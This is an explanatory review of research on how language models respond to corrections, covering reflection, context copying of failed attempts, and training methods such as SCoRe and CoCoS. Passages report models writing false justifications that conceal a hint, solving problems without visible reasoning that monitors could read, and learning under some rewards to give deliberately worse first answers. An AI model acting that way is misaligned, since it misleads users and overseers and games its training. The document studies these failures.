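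The method in *First Try Matters* also misses some useful reflection. It counts reflection only after the model has reached an answer, so when a model corrects a slip halfway through its first attempt, the correction is treated as part of a good first try. The recoveries from altered working show that models do this well. A model that corrects itself early and then approves its own conclusion would look much like the models in the paper.

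For minimal corrections, the later kind of reflection matters more, since a user can complain only about a finished answer. If a model usually ends a review by confirming its answer, it may change the detail the user named and then confirm everything else. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) lists "overconfidence", or wrongly assuming that there are no errors, among the reasons why models miss them. A user's objection rules out this cause, since it at least tells the model that something needs to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for one, could make good use of even that information in programming.

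### When the model was right and the experts were wrong

The strongest recent models solve hard problems so reliably that their answers can reveal other people's mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 correctly. At first the researchers thought it had missed several more, but when they rechecked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases.

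Astra solved the problems without seeing the experts' solutions. Its answers disagreed with the key, and people then found out why. This is strong evidence of accurate reasoning but weaker evidence of diagnosis, which requires a model to read a faulty solution and say where it went wrong. However, a model that can reliably solve a problem from the beginning often doesn't need a diagnosis. When told that its answer is wrong, it can discard the old solution and produce a new one, which removes the original error and everything that depended on it.

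Weaker models in the same study made errors with a clear source. GLM 5.3 got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems about the electrons in a material, which made its answers to later problems wrong too. If a user had pointed out one wrong result, correcting only that number would have left the others wrong, as in the example of the three prices. On another problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM took formulas for five dimensions from a published paper and used them unchanged on a problem with four. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed this error, because the formulas were correct but didn't apply to the problem.

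Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback from a human expert would greatly raise the accuracy of even the weakest agents, but they didn't test this. The one problem that no model solved was to find the equation that produced a given curve. This is close to diagnosis, because the model had to reason back from a result to its cause. But one problem can't establish a general weakness, and the researchers say that the solution to this one also relies on a loose reading of some terms.

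### From calculations to essays

Errors are easier to diagnose in a calculation than in an essay. Suppose a chatbot writes an essay arguing that a city should make its buses free because this would take cars off the road, and the user replies, "I don't find this convincing." The error might be the assumption that the new passengers would otherwise have driven, when many would have walked or cycled. The chatbot could respond by adding a statistic about air pollution and a more forceful conclusion, which would make the essay look better supported without correcting that assumption.

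In a physics problem, a false assumption usually leads to a wrong number. A model that checks the number against the right answer can then work back through the steps to find the error. An essay has no such number. Its faulty assumption may never appear in a sentence, so there may be no first wrong step to find. A user who calls the essay wrong could also mean something else, such as that the tone is off, the evidence is thin or they disagree. After revising, the model has no way to check whether it found the right fault.

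Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after someone has chosen a theory and a good question to ask about it. In their experience, current agents are poor at giving up a problem that proves too hard and finding a related one worth solving. They present this as an impression, and other physicists may disagree. But agents that spent six days on open-ended research behaved similarly, answering criticism mostly with caveats.

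Direct tests on open-ended work are rarer. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tests whether a model's second attempt repeats the same category of failure as its first, and reports systematic failures on an open-ended task. This is useful to measure because an answer can change completely and still fail in the same way, as when an essay about free buses swaps its pollution figures for traffic figures without fixing the original fault.

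*FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can identify errors in scientific papers, which lie somewhere between calculations and essays. GPT-5's estimated score was clearly higher than DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1's on errors in an algorithm or proof, but the two were practically level on errors in a paper's assumptions. The samples are too small to draw a firm conclusion from this difference. Skill at calculation could plausibly help more with finding a faulty proof than a faulty assumption, though, because an assumption can be wrong even when every later step follows from it.

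Models may still be able to diagnose a weak essay. They have improved quickly at locating errors in puzzles, and some of that skill may carry over. But 49 right answers out of 50 in physics are a poor guide to how well Astra would handle "I don't find this convincing". Researchers could test this by planting a false assumption in a good essay, giving a model a vague complaint, and checking whether the revision removes the assumption.

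### What an apology or a stated cause can show

A chatbot's explanation of what went wrong is weak evidence that it has found the source of the error. The apology that often precedes the explanation is also weak evidence, as the conversation about the number 9791 showed.

A stated cause is more informative, but a model can give a plausible cause without having found the real one. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for their answers instead of mentioning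 the hint.

Some of these omissions may be less serious than they look. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint counted as faithful under other measures. Even so, a reader can't tell from the text alone which explanations to trust.

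Models' written working is also becoming a less complete record of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

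This makes the length of a chatbot's explanation a poor guide to how deeply it reasoned about a correction. A chatbot that writes only "You're right, it should be 96" may have traced the error to its source without writing the search down, while another may write a page of careful-looking analysis that had no influence on its new answer.

We can treat the stated cause as a prediction. If the chatbot attributes the error to its rule for the 20% rise, it should now get the other two prices and the 50% case right. If the original working is available, we can also check the stated cause by backtracking. This means cutting the working at the step the model identifies, letting the model continue from there many times, and comparing the results with those from cutting at a random step. In the shuffled-object puzzles, cutting at the true mistake fixed 44% of the wrong answers, while cutting at random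 fixed 20%. A model that identifies the right steps should come close to 44%.

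## How an earlier answer pulls the next one towards it

When a user corrects a chatbot, the wrong answer stays in the context, and the chatbot is more likely to repeat text that is already there. It might therefore keep most of the old answer without checking that it is correct.

### Why models repeat what they have read

Language models learn by predicting text, and most text repeats itself. A name that appears once in a news story will probably appear again, and a contract reuses the same phrases throughout. A model that copies from earlier in the text therefore makes better predictions.

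Part of this copying comes from circuits called induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier place in the context that matches what the model has just written, and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. Suppose the chatbot's first answer about the three prices began "The final prices are 100". When the chatbot starts its second answer with "The final prices are", an induction head can find the earlier phrase and raise the probability of "100". The match depends on the wording, so this can happen even if 100 was wrong.

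Copying earlier text is usually helpful, since a chatbot must do it to keep the user's names and figures consistent across messages. But when the user has pointed out a mistake in that text, the same tendency pulls the model towards repeating the mistake despite the correction.

### Measuring the pull of a failed attempt

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which reason wins in small models that act through software tools. When such a model makes a faulty call to a tool, the software around it normally adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan compared the probability of the model writing that same call before and after this happens. If C is the context before the attempt, a the action that fails and o the error message, the corrective gain is

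G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

The gain is positive if the record of the failure made the model less likely to repeat the action, and negative if it made the model more likely to repeat it.

The record puts the text of the failed action in the context and also marks it as failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, n, which confirms the call without indicating whether it worked:

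copying effect = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

message effect = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)

The two effects add up to −G. Suppose the log-probability of the failed action is −8 before the attempt, −2 after a neutral acknowledgement and −3 after an error message. Copying adds 6 and the error message removes 1, so the gain G is −8 − (−3) = −5. The action's probability rises from about 0.03% to 5%. The error message helped, since the probability would have been about 14% after a neutral acknowledgement, but the model is still roughly 150 times as likely to write the action as before it tried.

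Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, all tiny by current standards. The main test simulated an office with 12 tools for jobs such as finding a contact or adding a calendar event. Gumaan made faulty tool calls by damaging correct ones, for example by writing a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool expected 2026-09-19. In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs and received real error messages.

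The gain was negative for every model in both tests. For tool calls it averaged −17.4, and the presence of the failed text accounted for 83% of that. When Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The error message slightly raised the probability of repeating a tool call, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again, and slightly lowered the probability of repeating a program. The models could therefore make some use of error messages, but copying outweighed it.

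The models could also have written something outside the four options, so the figure of 0.54 doesn't mean that they repeated half of their failed calls. The share of cases in which a model's most likely output was an exact copy rose from 0% to 19%. Almost all of these copies came from the three SmolLM2 models, and the Llama and Qwen3 models produced none.

The correct call also became more likely in most of the models, because it usually shared most of its text with the failed one. This suggests that copying makes near-copies more likely as well as exact ones, and so favours a small edit over a fresh answer. A small edit is the right repair for a misspelled tool name. If the error has a wider source, the same pull would favour 96, 200 and 50 over 96, 192 and 48, although Gumaan didn't test errors of that kind.

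### Describing, forbidding or deleting the failure

Gumaan shortened the error message to a bare category and, separately, added a hint about the right argument. Neither change clearly affected the probability that the model would repeat the failed call, as we would expect if the failed text is the main cause of repeats. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no difference either. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made a repeat somewhat more likely, and a second failure of the same call made it much more likely.

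Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, such as a badly formatted argument, worked much better. It removed 76% of the effect on tool calls. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the failed call and not from the explanation. For programs, the description made the gain positive.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks.

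| What followed a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message stay | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| A description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The software deletes the attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The call stays, but the software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt did worst because the model always chose its most likely next word. It had no earlier attempt to copy, but its context was unchanged, so it made the same call again. A model that chooses its words with some randomness would sometimes produce a different output, and Tyen and colleagues relied on this in their backtracking tests.

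There were only 24 tasks, so the lower repetition after a description or an instruction could be due to chance. The effects of deletion and blocking are clearer. The instruction raised the number of solved tasks, for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify, but none of the methods that acted on the failed text raised it.

Less repetition may not mean better correction. In one task, the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It sent the same faulty call five times in a row. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. This was a minimal correction that changed just enough text to get past the block.

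### Retries after a failure

Software that writes programs often gets several attempts at a problem, with each failed attempt left in the context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a formula for what this costs. If p₀ is the chance of success on the first attempt and p₁ the chance on any attempt that follows a failure, the chance of success within K attempts is

P = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

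Yang applies this to a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of a set of real programming problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. p₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds with a failed one in the context, has to be only 11.3% to match the actual 81.2%. Assuming eight steps per problem, Yang calculates that a failed attempt in the context makes an error 7.1 times as likely at each step.

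This ratio is weak evidence that the failed attempts did the harm. Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2%, so the formula was bound to reproduce it. Differences in difficulty could also explain both figures. Suppose the agent can solve only 81.2% of the problems, and solves each of those 93.7% of the time, whatever is in its context. It would then solve 76.1% of all the problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, even if the failures did no harm.

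Two other agents started every attempt afresh, and they fell even further short of the success rate predicted for independent attempts. One solved 33.2% of its problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with a predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to some problems being harder than others, but Verdent's problems must also vary in difficulty.

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry, the method that did worst in Gumaan's test. The two results are compatible because Yang's formula treats each clean attempt as a new random draw, whereas Gumaan's model made no random choices.

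### Editing the model's working

Another approach is to correct the old text. When a user points out a faulty step in a conversation, the step remains above their message. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the user rewrite the step in the model's working, as in a document with tracked changes. Software then puts the edit in bold, hides the numbers in the surrounding text and removes most of the text after the edit, since that text may depend on the mistake. Another model condenses the result, and the original model answers the question again from the condensed version instead of the conversation.

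Zhou and colleagues used the extra processing because they had found in early tests that lightly edited working could bring back the old wrong continuation. If the user corrected the second step but left the text close to the original, the model might still write the same wrong third step. We would expect this if familiar wording pulls the model back towards the old answer.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary messages on difficult exam questions, using three models that are now old. The table shows how often the models followed the correction and got the targeted step right.

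| Model | After a message | After an edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |

Editing also helped when the researchers changed the values in the questions. The model answered 58.8% of these new versions correctly when it had the corrected working in its context, compared with 27.2% when it had the full conversation. This is like asking the chatbot about the 50% case after it has corrected the three prices. The higher score suggests that the model could apply the corrected method and wasn't just repeating an answer.

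It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing the old text. The method also highlights the correction and shortens everything around it, and either change could help by itself. Correction rates fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues left out the text processing, but that step includes both the highlighting and the removals. In the large tests, most of the corrections were made by software that had the reference solutions, whereas real users would sometimes edit a step wrongly. The researchers warn that the model may then follow the wrong edit.

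### Revising without new information

If earlier text pulls the next answer towards it, repeated revisions should become more and more alike. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) reports this pattern in three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models answered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks, then revised their answers over ten rounds. In each round, the model read its last answer and tried to improve it without adding new information.

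The average edit distance between consecutive answers fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. The drop was 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, so the models weren't simply settling on correct solutions. In other runs, the researcher supplied one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a looked-up fact, and the amount of change then rose by 28%.

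DeVilling's post *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding* argues that without new evidence, each round applies almost the same process to almost the same text, so the answer settles whether or not it is right. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that copying is the cause. A model that can find nothing wrong with its answer would also change it less each time, and the instruction not to add information discouraged larger changes. The rebound after a new fact is also partly automatic, because the model then has something new to write. And by DeVilling's main threshold, only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini runs without an outside check had levelled off.

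DeVilling calls this a structural limit on self-correction. That claim is too strong, because Gemini 3 Flash later resolved 70% of real complaints without being shown them.

### Whether the pull survives in large models

Gumaan's results suggest that copying weakens as models grow. The gain was −23.9 for the smallest SmolLM2 model and −13.9 for the largest, which is about 13 times its size. A line through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out a single model can shift that estimate to as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Exact copying also seems rarer in stronger models. In Yen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 Coder Flash often resubmitted identical code, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

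Earlier errors can affect large models in other ways, though. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

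Even so, the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. This was true of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, all of which were almost perfect when the history was correct. The models seem to have continued the pattern of a conversation in which the answers are often wrong. They weren't repeating a particular wrong answer.

Qwen3 models with extended reasoning showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals, which may be why the errors didn't affect them. A chatbot that has to correct an answer usually can't ignore it. The models in this experiment received no complaint, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to one.

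A more direct test for newer models compares adding a critique with removing the old answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) does this with tasks that a user explains bit by bit, so the model often settles on a wrong interpretation early. A separate model lists what the user has asked for and checks the earlier replies against that list. The software then either adds this review to the conversation or replaces the old replies with the list and a record of the work that was sound.

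With GPT-5-mini, removing the old replies worked somewhat better than adding the review on three of the four kinds of task. On programming, the model solved 15.8% of the problems with the ordinary conversation, 52.6% with the review added and 57.9% with the replies removed. The corresponding figures were 4%, 32% and 48% on database questions, and 34.8%, 47.8% and 52.2% on choosing the right function calls. On mathematics, adding the review worked slightly better. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the two methods averaged 77.0% and 77.2% across the four kinds of task, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary conversation. Once GPT-5.4 had a good review, the old replies apparently did little further harm. The researchers had picked problems that models tended to fail, and most of the GPT-5-mini figures come from single runs, so the small differences may not mean much.

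Removing everything the model wrote can also destroy information it needs. In a simulated telephone helpline, the agent recorded the results of its checks only in its own messages. Every model scored 0% when the software deleted those messages, and between 68% and 79% when it kept them.

### From copied words to kept ideas

An induction head copies wording, but many minimal corrections keep an idea and change the words. DeepSeek's strength coach reworded its refusal every time but kept the same wrong reason, and ChatGPT found new objections to Karagila's proof. Gumaan's measurements can't explain these cases, because a paraphrase may share hardly any text with the original.

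Other evidence suggests that an idea in the context can also carry over. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 answer users' messages from 150 real conversations. Another model flagged about 14% of the answers as wrongly carrying over something from an earlier reply. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept to an earlier assumption, story or type of task after the user had corrected it or added details. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The new code still used the old version's way of measuring distance, which introduced a bug.

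The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 of the carried-over errors they retested disappeared. The length of the conversation is therefore unlikely to have caused them. But this result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in its context. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

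Huang and colleagues also found that one-sentence summaries of the old replies often led to better answers than the full replies did, but in Yen and colleagues' experiments, summaries lowered success on several kinds of task. Whether summaries help may depend on what the user wants next. More than a third of the messages in the real conversations didn't depend on anything earlier, whereas a model needs the details of an answer to repair it.

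*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* provides stronger evidence that ideas carry over from earlier answers. It used a reviewing model whose first job was to list what the user had asked for, normally by reading only the user's messages. When the reviewer could also read the chatbot's replies, the chatbot's later score fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics and from 53% to 11% on programming. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had said didn't solve the problem. A list of requirements doesn't need to include a solution, so the reviewer had probably picked up the chatbot's misunderstanding of the task. These were single runs, but the drops are large.

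None of these experiments varies the wording while keeping the idea fixed. In the price example, researchers could give a model the complaint about the first price along with one of three histories: one with the original answer, "100, 200 and 50", one with a paraphrase, such as "every price ends where it began", and one with no earlier answer. If only the original wording produced a minimal correction, copying would be the likely cause. If the paraphrase did so just as often, the idea alone would be enough to produce it. If the model made the same mistake with no earlier answer, the error would come from its weights or from the question, and editing the conversation history would not remove it.

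## Training experiments in which models learn to change little

Earlier text can influence an answer in any conversation, but a model may also learn in training to leave its answers alone. The best-known evidence comes from work on SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a training method that Kumar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2024. They wanted to teach models to correct themselves, and found that the obvious methods taught the models to make almost no changes.

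### Training on examples of corrections

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now a very old model, tried 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. After each answer, it received an instruction saying that the solution might contain an error, then wrote a second answer without any feedback on whether the first was correct.

Before any extra training, Gemini's accuracy fell from 52.6% on its first answers to 41.4% on its second. It corrected some wrong answers but changed more than three times as many right answers to wrong ones.

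Kumar and colleagues then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, both using Gemini's own answers. For STaR, an existing method, they collected pairs of attempts, kept only those in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and trained it to reproduce them. For Pair-SFT, they matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, even if the model had never corrected one to the other. They also tested each method with extra examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

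| Training | First answers right | Second answers right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with extra examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with extra examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Pair-SFT made the model's second answers slightly better than its first, but nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that the model corrected barely rose. With the extra examples, no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The model may have swapped some wrong answers for other wrong ones, but its second attempts left accuracy unchanged.

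It isn't surprising that the model learned this, since its revisions had lowered its score by 11 points and copying its first answer would avoid that loss. If the model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, copying is also the safest policy, and examples in which both the first and second answers are correct reinforce it.

The sizes of the edits, measured by the share of the text that changed between attempts (the edit distance ratio), fit this explanation. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned models mostly made small edits and often made none.

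Another weakness of fine-tuning was that the examples came from the model before training. During training, the researchers tested the Pair-SFT model on a fixed set of the original model's wrong answers and on the answers it was now writing itself. It got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. A model's mistakes change as it trains, so examples of its old mistakes become less useful.

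### Why rewarding right answers wasn't enough

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated examples because the model practises on its current answers. The researchers therefore used it to reward the model whenever its second answer was right. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases.

Models learn to change little because a right second answer earns the same reward whether the model corrected a wrong first answer or copied a right one. Suppose that, on 100 training problems, one version of the model solves 60 at first and then corrects 30 of the other 40, while another solves 90 at first and copies all its answers. Both end with 90 right second answers and earn the same reward. If the training also rewards first answers, at one point per right answer, the copying version earns 180 points and the correcting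 version only 150.

The two versions behave differently on new problems. The copying version may still do well if its skill at first answers carries over, but it can't correct a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. A collapsed model could be more accurate than before and still be no better at responding to a user's criticism.

The collapse follows from scoring only the final result when the model can reach that result without revising. It can happen even if the people who design the reward don't prefer small edits.

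### How SCoRe rewards a real correction

SCoRe's first stage removes the option of improving the first answer. The researchers reward the second answer and penalise any change in how the model writes the first:

reward = r₂ − β · D

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its first answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty keeps the first answers nearly fixed, the model can increase its reward only by writing better second answers.

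The second stage trains both answers together and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ is the score of the first answer, the second answer earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is the bonus multiplier. The table works this out for no bonus, for a multiplier of 2, and for the multiplier of 10 that the researchers used.

| First answer to second | No bonus | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
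| Right to right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −2 | −10 |

Without the bonus, a correction earns no more reward than a right answer left unchanged. With a multiplier of 2, it earns three times as much, and changing a right answer to a wrong one is penalized.

With or without the bonus, a right second answer earns more than a wrong one. When α is 2, the difference is 3 whether the first answer was wrong (3 against 0) or right (1 against −2). The bonus changes how much each case influences the training. Successful corrections are rare, and the bonus presumably keeps the far more common unchanged answers from outweighing them.

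The bonus for corrections could also encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. If we add the reward for the first answer, a correction earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. The researchers avoided this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a deliberately wrong first answer gains nothing from the later bonus. When they let the first answer share in later rewards, with a smaller multiplier, the model went back to not correcting its answers.

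### What SCoRe achieved

The researchers tested SCoRe on mathematics with Gemini 1.5 Flash and on programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro, using a benchmark called HumanEval.

| Test and training | First answers right | Second answers right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, none | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
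| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On mathematics, the model's score fell 11.2 points between attempts before SCoRe training and rose 4.4 points after it. This 15.6-point improvement is the paper's headline result, but 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers. The programming result is better evidence that the model learned to correct mistakes, because it repaired about a third of its wrong programs, up from about a sixth.

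The gain in mathematics is also small in absolute terms. On the 500 problems, the model corrected 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones. The gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.6 without the bonus and to 2.2 without the first stage. Each drop is about ten problems, so chance could account for part of it. With attempts beyond the second, accuracy rose slightly and then levelled off.

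On another programming test, in which the model repaired faulty programs written by PaLM 2, Pair-SFT scored 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. The untrained model scored 47.3%. Yet the table shows that Pair-SFT made the model's own programs slightly worse on average. Practice on supplied errors had taught the model to repair other models' programs but not its own, which fits the blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* found for a model's own errors.

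### Whether SCoRe's own edits are small

A reader commenting on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Kumar and colleagues objected that SCoRe's own edits are mostly small, so if small edits are a sign of failure, SCoRe seems to fail too. The same chart also shows a second group of STaR edits that are very large, with ratios around 0.7. A ratio above 0.5 means that the answers differed greatly in length or that the count treats a substitution as two changes.

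The size of a model's edits doesn't show whether they improved its answers. SCoRe was much better than STaR or Pair-SFT at choosing which answers to change. STaR changed whether the answer was right on 25% of the problems, but only about a fifth of those changes were improvements. Pair-SFT did so on 9% of the problems, with 60% of the changes being improvements, and SCoRe on 7.2%, with 81% being improvements.

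Some of the model's small edits also removed the whole fault. One program was meant to count the even and odd digits of a number, but it failed on negative numbers because it tried to read the minus sign as a digit. On its second attempt, the model added a short piece of code to take the absolute value first.

A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, though. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest possible size of a coefficient in a polynomial whose roots are different whole numbers. On its first attempt, it worked out that the roots multiply to 33 or −33 but didn't use this fact, and answered 2. On its second attempt, it used the fact and reached the right answer, 14. But two of the three sets of roots it compared don't meet the problem's conditions. In one, for example, the roots multiply to −99. The attempt still counted as a complete success because the reward checks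 only the final answer.

### Models that hardly revised to begin with

A model can barely change its answer when revising even if it was never trained on corrections. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had received no such training when *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* tested it. In 93% of the cases where its second answer was wrong, it had barely changed its program. Its accuracy rose only from 43.8% to 44.6%.

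SCoRe's first stage failed on this model. The penalty on the first answer grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. The researchers think this happened because the two answers were almost identical, so any training that changed the second answer also changed the first, which the penalty was meant to prevent. To test this, they fine-tuned a version of Qwen on pairs of its own first answers and different second answers by Gemini. After that, the same training no longer collapsed. Apparently SCoRe can teach a model to revise well only if the model already revises at least sometimes.

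Their own method, CoCoS, drops the penalty on the first answer and uses a different reward:

R = r₂ − r₁ + γr₁

In this formula, r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the two programs pass, so partial repairs also count. The researchers tried several values of γ, which sets how much credit the first program gets. With γ = 0, only the improvement counts, and the model learned to write worse first programs. With γ = 1, the reward is just r₂, and the model didn't learn to correct itself, as expected from the argument about copying. They chose γ = 0.5, so going from failing every test to passing them all earns 1, writing two perfect programs earns 0.5, and completely breaking a perfect program earns −0.5.

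This setting still rewards a correction more than a right first answer, but the first answers did not get much worse. Qwen's accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.2% between attempts, as it corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 1.8%. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B rose from 48.2% to 60.4%, while Llama-3.2-1B rose only from 57.2% to 59.4%.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a related failure in Korean. The researchers trained models that reasoned poorly in the language, then gave them 200 mathematics problems with the models' own wrong solutions. The training hadn't taught them to find and correct the errors. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already earns some reward, so it does little to teach correction to a model that almost never corrects anything.

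Two later methods address the copying problem. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces a chart. It first has the model write several second attempts from the same first attempt, so differences in their scores can't be due to the first attempt. It then trains both attempts together. *PAG* (2025) has the model judge its answer and try again only if it decides the answer is wrong.

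### Repeating an answer after "try again"

SCoRe trains the model without ever telling it that its answer is wrong, which limits what the experiment can show about chatbots. The model gets 60% of the problems right at first, so leaving an answer alone is usually correct. When a user says that the first price should be 96, the model no longer has that reason to leave its answer alone. It might still copy most of the answer out of habit, but SCoRe doesn't test this.

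Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They trained small models on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each problem once. They then asked the trained models to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where a model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

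Other models also became more repetitive after this kind of training. The share of different answers across attempts fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion weights and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion.

Liu and colleagues explain this with the probability that two independent answers are the same. If q(y) is the chance of answer y, that probability is

C = Σ q(y)²

If a model gives three answers with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance C that two independent answers match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates the probability on fewer answers. If the chances become 90%, 5% and 5%, C rises to about 0.82. Even if training hasn't made the model less willing to revise, a model that ignores the request to try again will then repeat its answer most of the time, and on some problems that answer is wrong.

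The remedy was to train the model over several turns, telling it to "try again" after each wrong answer. A right answer earned fewer points the later it came, and the model lost points for repeating itself. For a model with 3 billion weights, the success rate within five attempts rose from 79.7% to 88.5% on the kind of mathematics used in training, and from 66.8% to 85.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

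The MMLU gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the penalty for repetition teaches the model to work through the four options by elimination. The mathematics gain is more informative, because the model has to produce the right answer itself. But "try again" doesn't help the model find its error, and the model can avoid the penalty just as well by guessing a different answer as by working out what went wrong.

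### Training on written critiques

A critique gives the model more information. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations about mathematics with a teacher model. The teacher had the correct solution and explained each mistake, but almost never revealed the answer. Gemini earned a reward only if it reached the right answer within a fixed number of turns.

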